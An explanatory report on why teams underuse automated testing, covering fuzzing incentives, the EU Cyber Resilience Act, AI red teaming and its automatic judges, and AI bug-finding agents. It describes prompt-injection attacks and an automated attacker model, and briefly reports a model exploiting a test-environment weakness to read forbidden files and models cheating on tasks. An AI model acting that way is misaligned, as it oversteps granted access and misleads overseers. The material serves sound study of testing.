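Companies that buy a static analyser could at least check how many faults it finds, but only one of Ami and colleagues' 20 interviewees described doing this thoroughly. That developer's company, which makes car sensors, narrowed 10 to 15 tools to four and tried those on its own test set. Six other interviewees chose a tool only for its popularity, good documentation or ease of use, and four relied on earlier experience. Some had little choice because a manager had chosen the tool or the budget allowed only a free one.

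Ami and colleagues point out that this doesn't match the interviewees, who said they wanted a tool that misses few real faults. One reason is a lack of good tests. Many interviewees knew of no standard benchmark, and others thought benchmarks too simple or biased towards the vendors that helped write them.

Another reason may be that the person who chooses the tool has little to gain from a careful comparison. A well-known tool is easy to defend to a manager, and its misses usually stay hidden. Most interviewees weren't worried about undiscovered flaws in their analysers because they expected manual review to catch whatever the tools missed. Yet they had adopted the tools partly because manual review misses things. If people rely on each check to make up for the other's failures, nobody may feel responsible for finding out how well either works.

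### Payments for joining OSS-Fuzz

When one group does the work of automated testing and another benefits, one remedy is to pay the people doing the work. Google began doing this for OSS-Fuzz in 2017, explaining that joining the service and fixing what it found was often a lot of work for developers who might be doing it in their spare time. Projects could get $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for what Google called ideal integration, part of which depended on fuzzing more than 80% of the code.

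Google's later *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* offer up to $5,000 for joining and up to $15,000 for ideal integration. The programme also rewards coverage and findings. Contributors can earn up to $1,000 for each 10% increase in the share of code that a project's fuzzers reach, and up to $11,337 for a critical vulnerability found through a new integration.

It is unclear how Google's payments to OSS-Fuzz contributors affected adoption, because nobody has compared projects that were offered money with similar ones that weren't. SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid over $600,000 to more than 65 contributors, an average of roughly $9,000 each. OSS-Fuzz had several hundred projects by then, so many probably joined without payment, unless a few people integrated many projects each. Most projects still have low coverage despite the payments.

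A payment for set-up also leaves the later work to the maintainer. At $100 an hour, $5,000 pays for 50 hours, which may be enough to write the harnesses but not to maintain them and fix faults for years. Google has recently tried to reduce that work. Kilian and Ingram describe a system that attaches an AI-written fix to some OSS-Fuzz reports, after testing that the fix stops the crash and breaks nothing else. For now, Google's engineers also review each fix, partly because many maintainers already have more AI-written submissions than they can handle.

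### Customers and certificates

Customers can give a company a reason to work on security by refusing to buy without it. One of Ami and colleagues' interviewees had worked for a company that cared about security only if the client was strict. The certificates gave the company with the government client a direct reason to fix faults, because it could not release software with a vulnerability that its security team had found.

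Companies can meet other requirements by doing little more than having a tool. An interviewee in financial technology said their company chose its analyser to satisfy a regulation, possibly the card industry's standard, but couldn't remember which one. The same person said that 80% of the reports from a tool the company was using were false, and that the rest were rarely serious.

Target was certified about two months before the attack, and it had firewalls and software to detect malware and intrusions. The card industry's standard includes demanding rules, such as monitoring important system files for changes. But an assessor who visits in September can more easily check that a detection system is running than whether someone will respond to its alarm on a Saturday in November. One breach doesn't show that certificates are useless, since nobody knows how many attacks the required measures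 prevented at other retailers.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union is trying to shift more of the cost of insecure products to their manufacturers. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that connects to a device or network. Products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" (cyberresilienceact.eu, *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act*). This rule and most of the manufacturers' other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

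On its own, the rule could discourage testing, because it applies only to known faults. The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 counted a vulnerability as known if it appeared in a public database or if the manufacturer learned of it through its own testing, according to Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* (2026). A company that fuzzed its product before release could therefore acquire duties that a less careful competitor avoided.

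The Act counters this with a duty to test. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance the Commission adopted in July, says that manufacturers must test their products effectively and regularly for as long as they support them, generally at least five years. They must also review whether new threats call for new tests, so mechanically repeating the same ones isn't enough. They have to judge risks against the level of security the law requires, not against their own costs or commercial strategy. A company that installed a fuzzer and let its harnesses decay would probably fall short, but continuing to improve them would give it evidence that it had complied.

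The guidance also limits the burden manufacturers take on by looking for vulnerabilities. Freshfields, another law firm, says the guidance doesn't require them to fix every known vulnerability as soon as they discover it. Whether a vulnerability counts as exploitable depends on the circumstances, including any protections already in place.

The duty to report took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, as TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* explains. The duty doesn't cover a fault that only the company's own fuzzer has found, so it gives companies little reason to avoid fuzzing.

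As written, the Act rewards finding and fixing faults more than owning a tool. Much of its effect will depend on how closely regulators examine the tests. The guidance is not legally binding, and it won't be clear until well after December 2027 whether companies test more thoroughly or just produce more documents.

The Act does less for volunteers who write free software. It generally does not cover people who give software away without a commercial purpose, but it requires manufacturers who build that software into a product to exercise due diligence over it. Manufacturers therefore have a new reason to want the free libraries they use to be well fuzzed. They could write harnesses and fixes for those libraries themselves or pay the maintainers to do it, but they could also simply send the maintainers more reports.

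## Why do AI red teamers hold back from automated tools?

Many AI red teamers would like automated tools but don't rely on the ones they have, partly because programs still make many mistakes when they judge whether an answer is harmful. The largest AI companies automate much of their testing anyway, so underuse is more likely in smaller organisations.

### Seventeen interviews in China

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees worked for technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects, on systems including a social media bot and an AI therapist.

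Eleven of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated support but did not rely on the available tools. (The count of 15 probably leaves out two pilot interviews.) One, who worked on a bot that comments on social media posts, said the tools didn't fit the team's needs and that people still had to review some content because the tools couldn't judge it accurately. Another said the tools performed poorly, and a third said they were inaccurate.

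One team did adopt a language model, but by one interviewee's account it only had to supply test material, not judge answers. The interviewee, who worked at an outsourcing firm, needed large amounts of misinformation to test how a generative system would handle it. Scripts could collect false stories from the web, but convincing ones were scarce, so the interviewee had ChatGPT rewrite each one in several ways. The whole team adopted the method, and the red team then began to lead exercises that the defenders had led before.

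Ren and colleagues recruited people through social networks and then asked them for introductions, so the sample wasn't random. Even if the 15 red teamers had been chosen at random, a result of 11 would be compatible with a true share from about 45% to 92%. More than half of the participants had been red teaming for less than a year, and five of the 17 were university researchers. Beginners may find a tool a poor fit because they haven't learned to configure it.

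The interviews therefore show that some red teamers want automation but reject the tools they have. They don't show how common this is, especially outside China. They also can't show whether the 11 were right, because the complaints don't include the tools' names or how often they failed. If the tools were inaccurate, leaving them unused wasn't disuse.

### Late tests and lists of banned words

Eleven interviewees described red teaming that started after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, a serious finding can require expensive rework. One interviewee recalled that on the fifth day of a test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In another project, the red team found that it could interrupt the sensors used by a weather-prediction system. Managers were furious and ordered the red team to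 stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the problem.

Late testing probably makes automation less attractive. A team that gets one week with a finished product has little time to set up a tool, and may not test the product often enough afterwards for the tool to save as much work as it took to set up. If managers already resent the failures that people find by hand, the team also has little reason to want a program that finds more. But Ren and colleagues don't establish that these pressures kept anyone from using a tool, and the team that adopted ChatGPT did so despite them.

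Some interviewees tested against lists of banned words. An outside expert working on a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion online, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. At the social media company, four people divided a keyword list among themselves. A program can search answers for listed words almost instantly, so anyone who checks the answers by eye is probably underusing automation.

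But a faster search would not find harms that aren't on the list, and some companies may not want to look for them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, so that regulators would target another company.

### Why a harmful answer is harder to recognise than a crash

A crash is obvious and usually reproducible, but a language model's answer needs interpretation. Suppose a tester asks a model to help forge an invoice. The model might refuse but repeat the request in its refusal, or agree but give advice too vague to use. It might also write a story, with some realistic details, in which a character forges an invoice. Two careful people could disagree about whether the story is a failure.

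Researchers also define failure in different ways. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which an answer counts as harmful if the model partly complies, even with many caveats. Instructions that wouldn't work still count, because the scale measures the model's willingness to help. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the answer gives specific, usable guidance. A hedged answer with a few relevant facts could therefore count as a model failure under the first standard but not the second. A tool has to apply some standard, and it will seem inaccurate to a tester who has a different one in mind.

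The simplest automatic judges search for telltale phrases. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming program that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that the phrase-matching judges in most such programs recognise about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers.

This creates the same problem that static-analysis warnings do. If 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a judge will flag 18 of them along with 294 harmless answers. Fewer than 6% of its reports will be true, and a tester who reads them all will have good reason to call the tool inaccurate.

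### How often automatic judges agree with people

A language model can judge answers better than a phrase search can because it takes the whole answer into account. How much better depends heavily on what it is judging. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which studies defences for AI agents, an attack succeeds only if the agent takes a particular observable action. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a language model judge with two safety experts on 270 written answers. Timm and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, labelled 600 attempts to get dangerous information from models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests four judges on 2,746 answers to harmful requests. People had rated half of those answers harmful.

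| Study | What the judge had to decide | Agreement with people | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense-as-Skill* | Did the agent carry out the attacker's action? | 94% and 98% (two judges) | Counted some failed attacks as successes |
| Timm and colleagues | Did the answer give usable help? | 89% | Missed 24% of successes |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | Was the answer unsafe? | 87% | Missed about 13% of unsafe answers |
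| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Was an answer that another judge had flagged harmful? | 53% or 57% on average (the paper gives both) | Often made the same mistakes as other judges |

The last result is little better than guessing, but it doesn't contradict the others. The researchers asked people to label only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals. By the published counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) as harmful.

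Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 900 are obvious refusals and 100 are doubtful. If it grades every refusal correctly and 55% of the doubtful answers correctly, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. A judge can therefore have high overall accuracy and still do little better than guessing on the doubtful answers, where testers most need help. The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were specialised models that are now fairly old, so newer judges may do better on these answers.

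Timm and colleagues tested a newer judge that combined three separate ratings from GPT-5.4-mini. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of unsuccessful attempts. At its error rates, it would flag about 38 answers in the example with 1,000 attacks, of which about 15 would be real successes. A tester could read 38 answers much faster than 312.

But it missed 11% of successes in cybersecurity and 33% in biology, and it may miss more in ordinary use. For two of the four models, Timm and colleagues sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. If unflagged answers are more common in practice, the successes among them will make up a larger share of all successes. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because the people who labelled the answers weren't experts in biology or the other subjects.

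If the tester only wants to know whether a weakness exists, it matters less that the judge misses some successful attacks, because it has several chances to flag an attack that works repeatedly. These misses matter more if the judge always misses the same kind of answer, or if the tester wants to know how often attacks succeed.

Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When all the other judges misjudged an answer, the remaining one usually did too.

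Automation can also increase false positives. One attack in the same study tries a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about ten false positives over that many attempts. On one model, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

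The choice of judge can also change the result. *MultiBreak* (2026) tests attacks spread over several messages and compares two judges with people. One judge flagged many harmless answers, while the other flagged fewer but agreed poorly with people on some models. Switching judges could therefore change a product's safety score even if the product stayed the same.

People don't always agree with each other. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses automatic judges to detect whether models cheat on tasks and whether they admit it. The judges matched human labels in 88% of comparisons, while two people matched each other in 93%. The cases hardest for the judges were also the hardest for the people, so some of the apparent inaccuracy of automatic judges comes from questions with no clear answer.

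Automated judges do better when the grading task is simple, even outside English. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with native speakers using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge scored between 0.81 and 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when it only had to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. In Hindi, its score fell to 0.70 when it had to grade answers more finely.

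Red teamers are often right to distrust an automatic judge's final verdict, but that isn't a good reason to read every answer by hand. A team can use the judge to sort the answers, check the ones it flags, and read a random sample of the rest to estimate how much it misses.

### Are the tools good enough?

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), Sinha, Grimes and colleagues compare AI red teaming with ordinary security testing. Security testers have well-maintained tool collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, but Sinha and colleagues say AI red teamers have nothing comparable. They describe the existing tools as largely research code, often not regularly maintained or designed for large-scale use. Most test only the model, not the software around it, where an attacker may find an easier way in.

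Sinha and colleagues wrote a position paper arguing for merging the two fields, not a survey of how well each tool works. They also mention commercial products but say it is unclear how many people use them.

Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, give a more specific account of the better-known free tools:

| Tool | Purpose | Main limitations |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Scans language models for weaknesses | Relies heavily on fixed sets of attacks, makes many errors, hard to customise |
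| PyRIT | Automates attacks on generative AI | Needs carefully written prompts, has no formal reports, and its single-message attacks seldom succeed |
| Giskard | Tailors attacks to a description of the model | Users can't configure individual tests separately |
| Purple Llama | Tests for insecure code and filters harmful content | Less suitable for other weaknesses |

Lempinen and colleagues drew most of these criticisms from earlier reviews, so newer versions of the tools may have fixed some of them. They were also introducing a competing tool, whose judge was right 92% of the time.

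The limitations resemble the complaints about poor fit and inaccuracy in the Chinese interviews. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees had a manager who told the red team not to use attacks documented online, because engineers would already have fixed those weaknesses. A fixed set of known attacks is of little use to that team, but it is very useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness, which would be a waste of time to do by hand.

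Newer tools can do more than replay known attacks. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's free tool Petri comes with 362 starting scenarios, according to the online summary *Petri*. In each scenario, one model tests another using simulated users and software, and three models from different companies score the results. The UK AI Security Institute offers Inspect, a free framework for building and running evaluations.

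Red teams no longer have to build everything from scratch, but a company that sells a therapy chatbot, for example, still has to write scenarios about its own users, connect the tool to its product and compare the judge's assessments with those of people who understand therapy. This work may not be worth the time for a single test.

### How much the leading laboratories automate

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. During training, it earned a reward whenever an attack worked, while the models it attacked earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

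GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red teamers. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts either side made, so this comparison may have the same problem as the Crucible figures. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of one type of GPT-Red's attacks. But the model had trained against GPT-Red, so that figure is weak evidence of how well it would resist a different attacker.

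OpenAI trained its attacker on prompt injection, a task on which automatic judging works well. An injection succeeds if the AI system does something specific, such as sending a file to the wrong address, which a program can check. Training the attacker requires more verdicts than people could supply. It would be harder to train an equally good attacker to elicit subtle bias or bad medical advice, because it might learn to fool the automated judge instead.

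OpenAI still uses human testers too. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran new rounds of automated red teaming, repeated attacks from earlier tests, and had its staff and outsiders test the model. It also evaluated Astra on difficult requests, some of which came from human red teaming.

Anthropic uses a similar mixture, in which people decide what to look for and programs do most of the running and judging. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of one of its main tests, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 scenarios that people wrote. One model conducts each session and another scores it on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

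Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes this audit and discusses its possible blind spots. It also covers biology tests run by people and says that Anthropic pays crowd workers to attack its models. In one automated test, the model tried to influence simulated people. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because simulated people may not react as real ones do. An outside testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach.

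These documents list methods but not the hours spent on them, so we can't work out what percentage of the work is automated. They do show that two leading companies automate a large part of their safety testing. It is less clear how much government institutes automate. The UK institute's work on Inspect, a free framework, suggests that it automates many of its evaluations, but doesn't show how its staff divide their time.

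Smaller companies can't simply copy OpenAI, which trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). OpenAI also keeps the model for internal use, so a six-person red team elsewhere goes without it for lack of access, though the team may be underusing the free tools.

### What automation might cost the testers

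*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, by Zhang, Suh, Gray and Shen, gives three reasons for caution about automated tools even if they work well. Testers may not develop their skills if companies value only speed. Testers may also lose their say over what to test and what counts as harm. And tests designed to work on every system may miss harms that depend on a particular community or setting.

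Zhang and colleagues base the argument largely on content moderation, in which people remove harmful posts from online platforms. Companies automated this work to save money and handle more posts, but moderators came under pressure to keep up with the faster process, often without better support. Automatic filters also flagged acceptable posts, which gave moderators more to review. The filters wrongly removed pictures of women breastfeeding, and Facebook's filters failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

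The comparison with moderators makes these risks plausible, but it doesn't show that automation has made any AI red teamer less skilled. Moderators mostly apply rules to existing posts, while red teamers also invent attacks. Automating the repetitive work could give red teamers more time to invent them.

The study by Timm and colleagues shows how much skill can still matter. One experienced red teamer designed 500 attacks by combining known techniques, and a program generated 1,000 random combinations. On the two models with the weakest protections, 77% and 46% of the expert's attacks worked on most requests in at least one subject, compared with 6% and 2% of the random ones. Programs ran and judged all the attacks, so automation made the expert's skill more productive. However, the expert's advantage was mostly a higher success rate against weak points that the random search had already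 found. A company that only wanted to know where its model was weak could have learned much of that without an expert.

People may also be better at noticing new kinds of problems, and Chouldechova and colleagues write that manual red teaming remains critical for this. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) think that programs could do much of what people now call red teaming, but not the critical thinking the term originally meant. A program can send a therapy chatbot thousands of messages, but a person has to ask whether a chatbot should be giving therapy at all. The division of work between people and programs can change, though. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of prompt injection that worked on GPT-5.1, with success rates reaching 95% or more.

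Human testing can be narrow too. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes testers with limited time who kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The automated method it reviewed was narrow because its judge had learned from a dataset that covered only some kinds of offensive reply. A program that works through a long list of scenarios can cover more of them than tired people can, provided that the list is well chosen and the judge can detect the harms on it.

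The strongest argument for automation may be that it spares people from harmful material. Ren and colleagues' interviewees described reading and labelling violent or pornographic output. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, and team members supported one another informally or endured it in silence. One interviewee pointed out that people still have to label harmful material to train the tools meant to protect them from it.

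Whether a tool reduces exposure also depends on what managers do with the time it saves. In the earlier example, a person who reads all 1,000 answers sees 20 harmful ones. With the judge that Timm and colleagues tested, the same person would read only 38 answers, about 15 of them harmful. But if the manager fills the rest of the day with flagged answers from other tests, the person would again read 1,000 answers, and about 400 would be harmful, 20 times as many as before. Red teamers who expect that to happen have a reason to resist even an accurate tool.

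## Do AI agents that run the tests themselves remove the barriers?

An AI agent can now pick a target, build the software, run the tests and write the report. Finding a fault therefore takes people much less skill and effort than it used to, and some results are easier to trust because a program can confirm them. Incentives have changed much less. Somebody still has to judge each report and repair the code, and that person now receives far more reports.

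### Finding faults without a tester

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects. CyberScoop reported that seven of 90 teams reached the final.

The organisers had planted 70 faults in 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the finalists' combined results:

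| Type of fault | Total | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organisers | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) |
| Real, in C code | Unknown | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in Java code | Unknown | 12 | 11 |

DARPA also published higher figures, with 86% of planted faults found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Both higher figures are consistent with a total of 63 planted faults instead of 70, but DARPA doesn't explain the difference.

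The 18 real faults are better evidence that the systems work outside a contest, because nobody planted them. But the systems repaired none of the six faults in C code, where memory errors are often the most dangerous.

Patching took 45 minutes on average, and DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be finding a fault, patching one or assessing a warning, so $152 isn't the price of one repaired vulnerability. The finalists spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each planted fault they found. At $152 each, that would pay for about 2,360 successful tasks, which seems too many for seven teams and 70 planted faults, so the $152 may cover only the language-model fees, which came to $82,000.

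Even $6,600 is only a rough guide to the cost. A single user might pay less, because seven teams searched the same code, but the figure excludes the specialist work of building the systems.

After the final, the government offered the teams prize money for finding faults in real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports. That is about $10,000 per vulnerability.

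Someone who gets a finished agent needs much less skill and does much less work. In spring 2026, maintainers of the file-transfer program curl received a report from a scan with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Somebody else ran the model, so the maintainers had nothing to set up. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes the scan in a post collected with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

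The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three were false positives about behaviour already described in curl's documentation, and the other was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, hardly any of which were false positives.

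When a tool needs no set-up, the break-even formula compares only the time spent on triage with the value of what the tool finds. The curl scan was probably worth the hours spent on triage. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities, even though developers had fuzzed and analysed the code for years.

Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, but thinks all these tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than traditional analysers. "Anyone with time and some experimental spirits can find security problems now," Stenberg writes. If that is right, a project that handles untrusted data in C and has never used such a tool is probably underusing automation, because attackers can use one too.

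### Results that a program can check

Developers can trust an agent's report more readily when it includes an input that crashes the program, because they can rerun it. A written explanation of a supposed fault takes longer to judge, and calling the fault "confirmed" doesn't help if only the model that found it has confirmed it.

A machine-checked proof leaves people less to judge. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a proof checker verifies every step. Few projects use it because writing the proofs has historically required years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

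Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years and had to patch some libraries before it could complete the proofs.

Users don't have to trust the language model that wrote such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. Users do have to trust the checker, but it is a small program that people have verified separately.

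Some of Anthropic's proofs establish that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. In the earlier example of the image decoder that reserves too little memory for a very large picture, a fuzzer may never guess the width, height and checksum that trigger the bug. A proof has to cover every combination, so the attempt would fail until somebody corrected the multiplication, even with a size limit of one kilobyte. But a proof with a size limit might not cover the libxml2 bug, which needs an input of more than two gigabytes.

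A person also has to choose which property to prove. A proof that an online shop's software never misuses memory would not rule out a bug that lets customers use a discount code twice. So agents can remove most of the need to trust the proof, but a person still has to understand what the software should do.

Until recently, most teams were probably right not to use formal verification, because few products could justify years of expert work. Anthropic's project makes that decision worth reconsidering, especially for widely used libraries that handle untrusted data.

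### How AI changed the reports that curl received

Curl began paying outsiders for vulnerability reports in April 2019. By the time it stopped, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, roughly $1,150 each, according to figures that CoClaw collected from Stenberg's posts.

By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports described real vulnerabilities. Three or four members of a seven-person security team typically each spent 30 minutes to three hours on a report. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 30 to 240 per real vulnerability.

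People could submit reports at very little risk to themselves. A 1% chance of the average reward was worth about $11.50, which might be enough to attract someone who could have a language model write the report in minutes. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the curl project concluded the programme gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems.

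According to LWN, Stenberg tried several other measures before ending the payments. The submission form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned users, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little, but not enough.

The payments ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Curl also moved its reports from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, but soon decided this was a mistake and moved them back (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

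From March, the reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that about 15% to 16% were confirmed, even though nearly every report now showed signs of AI use. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate.

We can't tell from curl alone why the reports improved, because the payments ended while AI models were getting better. People from dozens of other projects, including Linux and Firefox, described the same trend in a poll Stenberg ran on Mastodon. That suggests better models were an important cause, although an informal poll is weak evidence.

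If each report still takes as long to check, curl's team now spends about 10 to 80 person-hours on triage for each real vulnerability, roughly a third of what it spent in 2025. But its total triage time has doubled because it receives twice as many reports. After triage, Stenberg also writes a patch for each real vulnerability, works out when the fault first appeared, and prepares a public explanation.

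In May, Stenberg was spending almost every day on security reports and worried about the health of the team. The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg announced in a post under *cURL and libcurl*. The maintainers needed a rest, and Stenberg didn't expect the reports to slow down.

Curl's maintainers trust many of the reports and want to fix the faults, so false positives are no longer the main problem. But the maintainers do most of the work, mainly for the benefit of companies that use curl. Stenberg has asked more of those companies to pay for support, which would let the project hire more developers.

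### Does repair keep pace with discovery?

Anthropic's programme for finding faults in open-source software has a similar bottleneck. Claude models look for possible vulnerabilities, and six outside security firms try to reproduce some of these findings before anyone reports them. Other findings go to maintainers without this check.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the programme's totals for May 2026, and Anthropic has published newer ones for November:

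| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Share of reviewed findings that were real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of reported faults without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460, even though the share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. Between the two dates, maintainers received between six and seven new reports for every fault they patched. The share of reports they acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%.

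These figures make repair look somewhat slower than it is, because many of the reports were recent, patches take time, and Anthropic may not know about every patch. *About this dashboard* explains that Anthropic removed many duplicates before publishing the November figures, so the two sets of totals aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, repair clearly didn't keep pace with discovery in this programme.

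The 94.2% figure also counts a fault as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The reviewers prioritized the most serious findings, so the rate may be lower for the roughly 30,000 they haven't reviewed. Anthropic calls human review the step that limits how many faults it can report.

A smaller project had a much higher repair rate. FuzzingBrain, an AI bug-finding system, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 36 of them (58%) when its creators described the work. Developers also fixed about 78% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs that Ding and Le Goues studied. So repair rates can be fairly high when reports arrive more slowly, although these programmes differ in many other ways.

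Finding more faults has less value when nobody has time to fix them. Suppose a maintainer can repair five faults a week. If an agent finds five a week, the maintainer can repair them all. If it finds 50, the maintainer has to sort through the list and can repair only the five worst. The longer list is more useful if it includes a critical fault that the shorter one would have missed, but it isn't ten times as useful.

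Agents can also write patches, as the finalists' systems did in DARPA's contest, but maintainers still have to review them. Curl uses AI tools to check proposed changes. Stenberg says the tools often find problems after human reviewers can't find any more, but aren't good enough to replace those reviewers. Stenberg also wants a person to take responsibility for every change. Curl runs on billions of devices, so refusing to merge a patch that no person has reviewed is sensible.

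### When expert staff keep work for themselves

OpenAI's researchers have the skill to use agents and access to some of the best ones, so if they still do some work themselves, it must be for another reason. They use agents heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Total use had recently been doubling about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

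These researchers don't seem averse to automation in general. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. But some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop" (The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026)).

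In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. It also reports that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

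Whether delegation saves time depends on how long a person spends briefing the agent and checking its work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, a failed attempt is useless, and the researcher always notices a failure. Delegation then saves time only if briefing and checking take less than three hours multiplied by the success rate:

| Type of task | Success rate | Most time to spend on briefing and checking |
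|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% | 2 h 22 min |
| Average delegated task of two to four hours | 46% | 1 h 23 min |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% | 45 min |

A researcher could sensibly delegate the monitoring but write the code personally. Unnoticed mistakes make delegation even less attractive. If one delegated task in 20 contains an error that later loses the researcher two working days, the average loss is 48 minutes per task. Delegating the average task then saves time only if briefing and checking take less than 35 minutes, and delegating the code saves no time even without them.

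OpenAI has had to correct AI-generated work after releasing it. On 6 October 2026 it published mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. It withdrew the three because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

Work can also pass automatic tests without being ready to use. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that developers couldn't easily use as it was because of problems with its tests, formatting or general quality. Agents have improved a lot since then, but benchmarks that score work automatically may still overestimate how useful it is. A team that chooses an agent by its benchmark scores could therefore spend more time on corrections than it expects.

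A model can be worth using even if its work falls short of an employee's standard. A draft that needs an hour of correction saves time if writing it from scratch would take three. These shortcomings are a good reason to check agents' work, but they don't show that people should do all these tasks by hand.

### What a team would have to record

OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate to agents. Nobody outside the company can tell how agents would have done on the tasks researchers kept for themselves. Researchers were right to keep those tasks if agents would have succeeded at them less often, but if the success rate would have been about the same, some researchers were probably underusing agents.

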